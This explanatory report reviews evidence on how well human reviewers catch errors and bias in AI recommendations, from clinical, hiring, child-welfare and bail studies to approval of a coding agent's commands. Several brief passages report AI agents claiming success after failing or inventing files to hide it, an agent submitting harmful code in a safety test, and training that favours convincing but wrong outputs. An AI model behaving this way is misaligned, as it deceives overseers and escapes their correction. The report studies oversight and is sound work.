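Schlicker and colleagues expected the group that judged before seeing the recommendation to catch more errors. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. The standard error of that gap is about 7 points, so the gap is only weak evidence that judging first does harm, but the trial provides no evidence that it helps.

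In the last block, the AI's answers were wrong, and participants whose first answer was also wrong already agreed with it. Participants could therefore move towards the AI only by giving up a right answer for a wrong one, and they did this often enough to end up below their unassisted accuracy.

On any single recording, giving way may have been reasonable. Suppose a participant is right 80% of the time unaided and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are unrelated and they disagree, the odds that the AI is right are

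(0.96 × 0.20) : (0.04 × 0.80) = 6 : 1.

But the same participant should expect to disagree with such an AI on only about two recordings in ten, and in the last block they would have disagreed on about eight. The run of disagreements was the evidence of a malfunction, and it is hard to notice when judging each recording separately.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned themselves before they questioned the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence in the unassisted answers fell, although accuracy did not. The researchers note that the blocks always came in the same order, and that they cannot separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from the effect of the mismatched display.

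The result seems at odds with *To Trust or to Think* (2021), whose subtitle states that cognitive forcing functions can reduce overreliance on AI. However, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on checking whether clinicians and language models make the same mistakes, cites an earlier trial, from 2014, in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic error among medical students. Recording a first answer still lets an organisation measure appropriate reliance, even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

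### How much expertise protects

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

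| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the detection rate, but very experienced radiologists still misjudged more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. The drop in scores between the columns probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column. A group with no suggestions would have separated the two effects.

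Similar results go back two decades. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. It also cites a 2003 study of electrocardiograms, in which physicians were more accurate with correct advice than without any, and much less accurate with wrong advice. The 42% in the heart-sound trial falls within the mammogram study's range, although the tasks and the people differed.

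*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports on a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Right advice increased the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. The paper also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

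Physicians also reject good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well on its own. A later trial with patient-care tasks found a modest improvement. These trials measured whether access to a model helps physicians, not how many of its errors they catch. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* attributes such results partly to physicians dismissing accurate suggestions that conflict with their first impressions and accepting wrong ones that agree with them.

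### Biased résumé recommendations

Every case in the medical experiments had a right answer. A recommendation can also be unfair without being wrong about any single person, and laws often rely on human reviewers to prevent such unfairness.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct racial bias in hiring. They analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuited to the job, to check whether participants were paying attention.

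Participants began without AI and then saw simulated recommendations with different degrees of bias. For the moderate level, the researchers copied the preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking résumés. At the severe level, the system recommended both candidates of one group and neither of the other. Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst.

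| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and corrected severe bias only a little. They followed recommendations that contradicted common racial stereotypes as readily as those that matched them, so their own prejudices can't explain the pattern. When the system recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for those jobs. Previous hiring experience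 made no clear difference.

The table shows that people mostly went along with a system that recommended every candidate of one race and none of the other. That is less reassuring than Wilson's statement, quoted by the trade publication HR Dive, that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious".

The experiment's design made the recommendations easy to follow. Participants had to choose three of four equally good candidates, so they needed a tie-breaker, and taking the AI's suggestion did not lower the quality of the shortlist. The system never recommended the unsuitable candidate, so the experiment didn't test whether people would have accepted an unqualified person on its advice. Participants also met each level of bias only once, so they could not see a pattern build up over hundreds of applicants.

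Participants' attention was also limited. The researchers discarded 15% of the scenarios because participants had picked the unsuitable candidate. They later removed others because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 scenarios.

One group of participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, before the résumé task. They were generally more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, by about 13 points in some comparisons. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so another experiment is needed before the test can be considered a remedy.

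### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory system

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a different result with professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each person made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

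The applicants were real people. In an earlier stage, 528 members of the public had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much money to return to someone who had lent it to them. The professionals saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had done.

Some professionals decided without AI. Others saw grades from a "fair" system, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, which is more warning than many reviewers get.

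The professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI's overall grades differed by two points, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use automated advice, rather than automation bias.

The discriminatory system still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The discriminatory system turned the preference for women into a preference for men and increased the disadvantage of Italians. The fair system removed the preference for women but not the bias over nationality. Professionals also acted on their own stated preferences as much with either system as without AI.

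A small influence on each choice can produce this effect. Suppose 1,000 people each choose between a man and a woman who are otherwise alike, and a system that favours men raises the chance of choosing the man from 50% to 55%. They then choose 550 men and 450 women, although the advice changed only 50 decisions. An employer who saw how often staff disagreed with the system might wrongly conclude that they were neutralising its bias.

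The professionals had a financial reason to accept the generic system's discriminatory advice, because most would have earned significantly more by always following either system. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 volunteers put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the advice and said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

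The two hiring experiments found differences in how closely people follow AI. Wilson and colleagues used nearly interchangeable candidates and a short time limit, while Gaudeul and colleagues warned participants, had them state their own preferences first and paid them by results. In both, the average decision moved toward the system's bias, and the reviewers did not remove the bias.

### Better than the person, or better than either

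Experiments that compare people with and without AI often report an improvement, but that comparison doesn't show whether the people improved the AI's performance. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines both effects in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

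They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which makes results from different tasks comparable:

g ≈ (average score together − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation.

A *g* of 0.5 means that the person and AI together did better by half a standard deviation. The average was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) when compared with people alone, so the AI usually helped. The average was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) when compared with whichever of the two did better alone, so using only that one would have been better on average.

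Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as examples, show how the answers can differ.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With hotel reviews, people working with the AI did 14 points better than people alone but four points worse than the AI alone. A study without an AI-only comparison would have reported a success. With birds, people working with the AI did better than either did alone.

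Across the experiments, combining people with AI beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Review is also more likely to do net harm when the AI is accurate.

This result is a problem for anyone who relies on review as a safeguard. Organisations tend to adopt a model because it outperforms their staff, but staff were least likely to improve the model's decisions when it did.

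Results varied widely between experiments. The average effect of combining people and AI was negative (−0.27) on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. It was positive (0.19) on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, although that sample was too small to rule out zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work into separate parts in advance, and their results were positive on average but inconclusive.

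### When people add value

A person can correct a model's error only if she does not make the same one. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that this condition decides whether a clinician and a language model should be used to check each other. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases and a clinician on 200. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 20 cases, so the clinician's judgement could correct up to about 80 of the model's errors. If she finds the same cases difficult, the model's 100 errors might all be among her 200, and her judgement could correct none of them. She is 80% accurate in both cases, so an employer can't tell from her accuracy alone whether she will be a useful reviewer.

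The reviewer must also recognise which of the two answers is right when they differ. People usually learn this from experience, and participants got little of it in the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in the meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session with no practice and never told participants the right answers. The median number of cases was 30. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback on the right answers.

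Results looked better with feedback. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, the average *g* was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its outputs, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may help only someone who can find out whether such explanations tend to accompany right answers.

This is encouraging for human reviewers but far from settled. The estimate for feedback with explanations rests on 24 of the 370 results, and its credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned whether participants received feedback, so another difference between the studies could explain the contrast. Berger and colleagues say that experiments must test this directly. In three studies with data on individual cases, they also found that participants learned to follow a better AI over time only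 when they had informative signals.

Like the studies that Berger and colleagues criticise, the heart-sound trial never showed participants the right answers. They had to infer the malfunction from their own disagreements with a system they believed to be 96% accurate. The result applies to reviewers who work without feedback, and people who learned the outcome of each case might have noticed the malfunction sooner.

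### Errors that survive human approval

In the heart-sound, mammogram and résumé experiments, researchers chose which wrong or biased recommendations to show. Training a language model on human feedback may itself favour wrong answers that people find convincing.

Training a model on reviewers' preferences can lower their detection rate even while the model improves. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Sixty are plainly wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other 40 are persuasive, and reviewers catch 15% of them. In all, they catch 60 errors. Now suppose further training on the same reviewers' preferences removes 50 of the plain errors and none of the persuasive ones. The model makes only 50 errors, but reviewers catch 15 of them, so their detection rate has fallen from 60% to 30%.

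The reviewers still miss fewer errors than before, 35 instead of 40. But if training removes only 30 of the plain errors and makes another 20 persuasive, the model gives 70 wrong answers, and the reviewers catch 18 and miss 52. The developer would see fewer errors and higher approval even though the reviewers missed more errors.

Fluent writing could add to the problem. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that confident language may make an output seem more certain than it should, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly. The numbers above are hypothetical, and how far training shifts the balance depends on the task and how carefully people judge the answers. The example still shows why a detection rate measured on planted errors may not carry over to the errors of a model that the same kind of reviewer helped to train.

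### From the laboratory to practice

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed earlier evidence and concluded that people cannot reliably perform the oversight functions that policies give them. The newer experiments support this conclusion, but they don't show that reviewers are useless. Participants in the heart-sound trial corrected more than half of the errors of a system that was always wrong, which would matter a great deal to patients.

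Errors are usually much more common in experiments than in practice. Half of the recommendations in the heart-sound trial were wrong, as were 12 of the 50 mammogram ratings. A caseworker reviewing a model with a 3% error rate would see about one error in every 33 claims. Schlicker and colleagues point out that staying vigilant is especially hard when a system has worked flawlessly before, so the caseworker might catch a smaller share of errors than participants in the experiments did.

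Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how often the model is wrong. With a detection rate of 58% and a false-correction rate of 16%, the rough figures from the heart-sound trial, reviewers remove more errors than they add only if more than about 22% of the outputs are wrong. A model with that error rate would probably not stay in use for long. The 22% is only a rough guide because the two rates come from different blocks. The calculation also counts every error equally. If wrongly stopping a family's payments does ten times as much harm as wrongly continuing them, an agency might accept more errors overall to avoid wrongly stopping payments.

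Participants had less at stake than real reviewers. No patient was harmed by a missed murmur, and Wilson and colleagues paid participants a fixed $8.65 for about 25 minutes. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, or more deferential if they expect more blame for wrongly overriding the system than for wrongly following it. The professionals who put their employer's interests first suggest that real incentives do not always favour correction.

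Expertise helped the radiologists, but Schlicker and colleagues found that physicians' experience made no difference, and the meta-analysis found no significant effect of participant type. The heart-sound trial had only 11 experienced doctors from various specialties, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Relevant expertise, such as knowing how farm work is organised, probably matters more than seniority.

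Real reviewers often have more information than the participants did. A physician can examine the patient, look at earlier tests and ask about symptoms. The laboratory tasks removed most of these sources, which may have made errors harder to catch. But more information helps only reviewers who have time to use it. Unlimited replays did not prevent the failures in the heart-sound trial, and Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, time pressure and competing demands to make review harder in a clinic.

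The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared before July 2023, and AI models have improved greatly since then. If the pattern from those experiments holds, people will add less on tasks where a model is better than they are, and the number of such tasks is growing. People may still help in cases where the model fails and they do not, but if those cases are rare, that help will barely affect an average over ordinary cases.

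Long experience with one system could help a reviewer catch its errors. Participants had 40 recordings to discover that the AI was failing, whereas a caseworker may use the same software for years and learn which kinds of claim it gets wrong. But to learn this she has to find out how her past decisions turned out, and the agency learns of few of its errors.

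## What reviewers do in hospitals, courts, agencies and software work

There are fewer studies of reviewers at work than of volunteers in experiments. But in a few cases, researchers have compared the system output that reviewers saw with a better answer that emerged later.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of administrative records into a score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the chance that a child will enter care outside the home, and another the chance that someone will report the child again. Screeners see the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report. If a child scores 18 or more for placement in care, the tool labels the report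 a "mandatory screen-in". A screener can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries were returning zeros instead of the real values, which made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Most differences were small, and some arose only because information about a case had changed since the call. Others were large enough to add or remove the "mandatory" label.

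Screeners investigated 66% of all reports with the label, but 57% of those that should not have had it. They therefore overrode 34% of all labels and 43% of the wrong ones, so their override rate for correct labels must have been somewhat below 34%. The screeners could tell wrong labels from right ones to some extent, but they still investigated most of the reports the tool had mislabelled.

Screeners did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. After social workers visited the families, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose score should have been higher, and for 15% of the other investigated reports. The county's decisions to open cases are stronger evidence than the recalculated scores,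 which are only the same model's estimates from better data.

The screeners may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They had listened to the call and could check the county's records, which still showed the family's history correctly, so they could reach a sound decision by giving the score little weight. But they did not ignore the tool altogether. Among reports whose recalculated score would have earned the label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as its staff can handle.

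Studies disagree about how review affected racial disparities. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool neither clearly widened nor clearly narrowed them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research finding that the Allegheny tool's predictions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. But *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment on child protection, found that giving workers access to the score reduced racial disproportion in investigations of children with low scores, so the score seems to have corrected the workers' decisions.

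The county fixed the fault and kept using the tool. A second version replaced the first in December 2018 (Allegheny County, 2019), and the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still says that screeners use the tool alongside their own experience.

### One radiologist or two

In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, a radiologist still read every examination, but the software determined whether a second radiologist read it too. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancer.

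In the trial's earlier results, screening with AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers without increasing false positives, according to *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* in the trade publication AuntMinnie.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported what happened to the women after screening. Its main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

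| | Screening with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate fell, contrary to AuntMinnie's headline, but the fall was not statistically significant. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement as no worse if it was unlikely to raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly met that standard. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant.

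The figures in the table imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, while the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Some of the extra cancers might have appeared later, and others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which is somewhat reassuring.

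MASAI is the best evidence here that people and AI can do well together in routine work, because it randomised patients and followed them afterwards. But it compared two complete arrangements, so it can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, or separate the benefit of using AI to sort examinations from the benefit of using it to help read them. Gommers and colleagues concluded that clinics could consider adopting the AI-supported arrangement.

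### Face matches and bail decisions

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with those of people the police are looking for, and an officer then judges whether each match is right. Green cites a 2020 study by Fussey and Murray of how police in London used such a system. Officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. At least two-thirds of the matches they accepted must therefore have been wrong.

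In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Green describes this as the first known U.S. arrest caused by faulty facial recognition. The officers had the authority to reject the match.

American judges, by contrast, often don't follow the advice they receive. Many courts give judges a risk score for each defendant awaiting trial, sometimes with a recommendation to release or detain. Green reviews evidence from several jurisdictions, published between 2006 and 2021, that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release people, which increased detention. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

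De-Arteaga and colleagues describe how this happened in Kentucky, citing a 2019 study by Albright. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the tool more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Suppose a tool gives the same low score to 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants, and judges detain 20% of the Black defendants and 10% of the white ones. They would detain 100 more Black defendants than white ones, but someone who audited only the scores would find no difference between the groups.

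A judge who departs from a risk score is not necessarily making a mistake, since judges have to consider things the score leaves out. It is also hard to prove that a particular detention was unnecessary, because no one sees what the defendant would have done if released, just as a bank that refuses a loan never sees whether the applicant would have repaid it. The racial difference is harder to defend, unless the two groups also differed in some legitimate factor missing from the scores.

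De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of sentencing recommendations in Maryland that contained human errors. Judges tended to discount mistakenly severe recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. In Allegheny County, by contrast, screeners corrected scores that were too low much more reliably than scores that were too high. A single detection rate would have hidden which kind of error reviewers tend to miss, and that matters a great deal to the person concerned.

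### Approving a software agent's commands

A coding agent is a language model that writes software, runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer. Many agents ask for permission before they act, so the developer is in the loop in the strict sense. Users of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

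Like any override rate, this one is ambiguous, because most commands are probably safe. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they are willing to disagree. But the two figures may measure different things. A user can reject a plan simply because she wanted something else, while a rejected command more often means she saw a danger.

The 97% figure also excludes permission requests that never appeared. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

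To measure detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, as the command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which a separate model, called a classifier, decides whether to block each action. The published totals give this breakdown:

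| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so having them review everything it allowed would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. They did worse on these commands than on the ones the classifier caught, which suggests that the same commands were difficult for both.

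Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when its agents run longer without interruption, so these results need independent confirmation. The testers had no codebase of their own to protect, and they might have been more careful at work. The article doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

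Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so people with riskier projects may have preferred manual approval. Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, it does not give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

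On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The agent now asks the user mainly when the classifier has blocked something, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems in use, but its experiment gives little reason to expect them to do this well by clicking through permission requests.

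Some of the evidence on users is more encouraging. Digital Watch, in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, summarises an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users approved steps automatically more often than newer users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to watching for trouble (being "on the loop"). The summary does not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

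Review by someone outside the project can also work. During a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and a human reviewer rejected it, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*.

### Volume and time

De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 reports on which Allegheny's screeners had a choice. Even if all of these had arrived in the 17 months after the launch, the whole hotline would have received about 23 such reports a day. Anthropic says a single developer may face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often during other work.

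Suppose a developer receives 200 requests to approve commands in a day. Reviewing them takes an hour and 40 minutes at 30 seconds each, or ten minutes at three seconds each. On a normal day nearly all the commands are safe, so the result is the same either way and she sees no benefit from the extra hour and a half.

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who approved things quickly from the start. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

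Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this problem approval fatigue and argue that the work itself partly causes it. An agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. The user is supposed to check all of this while pursuing the goal she started the agent for. She also has to remember what the agent has already done and foresee what each step might lead to, and most interfaces don't help with either.

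People cope by using shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the faulty code, and the developer may have no other reason to look more closely.

Hiring more reviewers or sending them fewer cases would reduce reviewers' workload. MASAI reduced it by 44% without a measurable loss of quality, because the software identified examinations for which one reader was enough. If the AI had often rated cancers as low-risk, the same reduction would have left the women who most needed a second reader with only one.

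### Information the system did not have

A reviewer with her own source of information can correct a system's errors even if she doesn't understand how it works. Allegheny's screeners had two such sources, the call and the county's records. If they had seen only the score, they would have had no basis for investigating a family whose history the tool had replaced with zeros.

The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had displayed its inputs, screeners might have spotted the zeros and reported the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. Green cites experiments that support the second possibility. In those experiments, transparency made people less able to detect a model's errors, and explanations led them to trust wrong recommendations more.

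The officers in Detroit made the arrest solely on the basis of a computer match, so the human decision added nothing to the match. A match can be a useful place to start an investigation, and the officers could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest.

Reviewers don't always need separate information. MASAI's radiologists looked at the same images as the AI, and together they still found more cancers than two radiologists without it. Two readers can notice different things in the same image. But a developer who reads an agent's own description of a command may see only what the agent included. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents reported success after failing, or made up files to hide the failure. A developer reading those reports would have had to open the files herself to discover the problem.

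Even a well-informed reviewer may give too much weight to whatever the system measures. In experiments that Green cites, judges, law students and members of the public who saw a risk score unknowingly paid more attention to risk relative to other considerations, such as the burden of detention on the defendant. A judge could therefore read the whole file, believe that the score was only one factor among many, and still reach a different decision because of it.

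### The cost of disagreeing

In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a report labelled "mandatory", but not to follow the label. Investigations of high-scoring reports increased after the launch, which may be partly because the score was informative and partly because overriding it took extra work. The data can't separate the two. Screeners still closed about a third of the labelled reports, so the requirement did not prevent disagreement.

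The approval rule was a reasonable precaution, because wrongly ignoring a high score might leave a child in danger. But a screener could start an investigation based on a wrong label without consulting anyone, and a needless investigation can also harm a family.

Judges may face a different pressure. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the public can identify the decision and blame the judge, but nobody can tell when a detained defendant would have caused no trouble. This would help explain why judges so often overrode recommendations to release defendants, though it would not by itself explain why they treated Black defendants differently from white defendants with the same score.

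A developer who rejects a command mainly delays her own work, because she then has to find out what the command was for and suggest an alternative. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, told Anthropic that permission requests had been pushing its engineers towards switching the checks off entirely. Mitchell and colleagues add that employers discourage careful review when they measure staff by how much they produce, or when the person who approves the work benefits from its approval.

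But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on automation when they expected to answer for their decisions. The effect probably depends on which decisions they have to justify. If the benefits agency asks its caseworkers to justify only their overrides, their safest course is to agree with the model. They would also need reasons for agreeing if the agency asked them to justify a sample of all their decisions.

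### Loss of skill

Even a rested reviewer with time and good information needs to know how to do the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as an automated system does more, so they are less prepared when it fails. The cases it leaves to them also tend to be the unusual ones, which require the most skill.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They distinguish people who lose a skill from people who never acquire it. An experienced programmer who has reviewed an agent's code for a year may get slower at finding faults, while a beginner who has always used an agent may never learn to recognize them. Experts can be like beginners in this respect when they use an agent outside their own field, as when a programmer has it write in a language she doesn't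 know.

The first screeners to use the tool in Allegheny County had learned to assess reports without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired later would also correct wrong scores, but their data could not answer this. The most encouraging result about reviewers in public agencies may therefore depend on experience that is harder to gain once the tool is in use. The same could be true of MASAI, since radiologists working in 2021 had almost certainly learned to read mammograms before AI was common in screening.

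Direct evidence of skill loss is only beginning to appear. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The study's title refers to a "deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence". The researchers observed doctors at several medical centres and did not randomly assign them to work with or without AI. Such a study can show that unassisted performance fell after AI arrived, but other causes, such as a change in the patients whom doctors examined without AI, are harder to rule out.

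*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and presents no new data. Some of the evidence it cites is developers' own accounts of losing concentration, and Mitchell and colleagues describe their evidence on brain activity during essay writing as initial. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search engine results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to read, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The first point is a persuasive explanation of why the task is hard, but it does not prove that people get worse at it over the years.

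Skill loss and fatigue are separate problems. The decline from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers happened within one session, which is far too short for anyone to forget how to read a command. A break might restore their attention. A caseworker who has not assessed a claim on her own for three years needs practice, which a shorter queue or more rest would not replace.

Weak review can also affect the next version of a system, because training on human approval can favour outputs that convince reviewers but are not necessarily correct. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tired users of agents could strengthen this effect, since they are more likely to approve a confident summary than a long list of doubts. They describe this as a possible feedback loop and have not measured it in a deployed agent.

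## What the law requires of human review

Most laws on human review set conditions, such as the reviewer's authority or training, but don't specify how many errors the reviewer must catch. Green surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by the principle each emphasises.

| Kind of rule | Documents | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Passed or proposed laws |
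| Insistence on human discretion | 14 | One law, three pieces of official guidance and ten documents on American risk-assessment tools |
| Demands for "meaningful" human input | 7 | Two passed or proposed laws and five pieces of official guidance |

The totals partly reflect what Green searched for. Eleven of the 20 laws in the first row are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a related directive on law enforcement and nine national laws that implement the GDPR. The ten documents on risk-assessment tools include material from the tools' developers, and Green chose these tools because they were controversial. He finished the survey before the EU adopted its AI Act, so it includes the 2021 proposal instead of the final Act.

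### Limits on "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known rule of this kind. With several exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a claimant's housing payments would have such effects, but sorting her letters by language would not.

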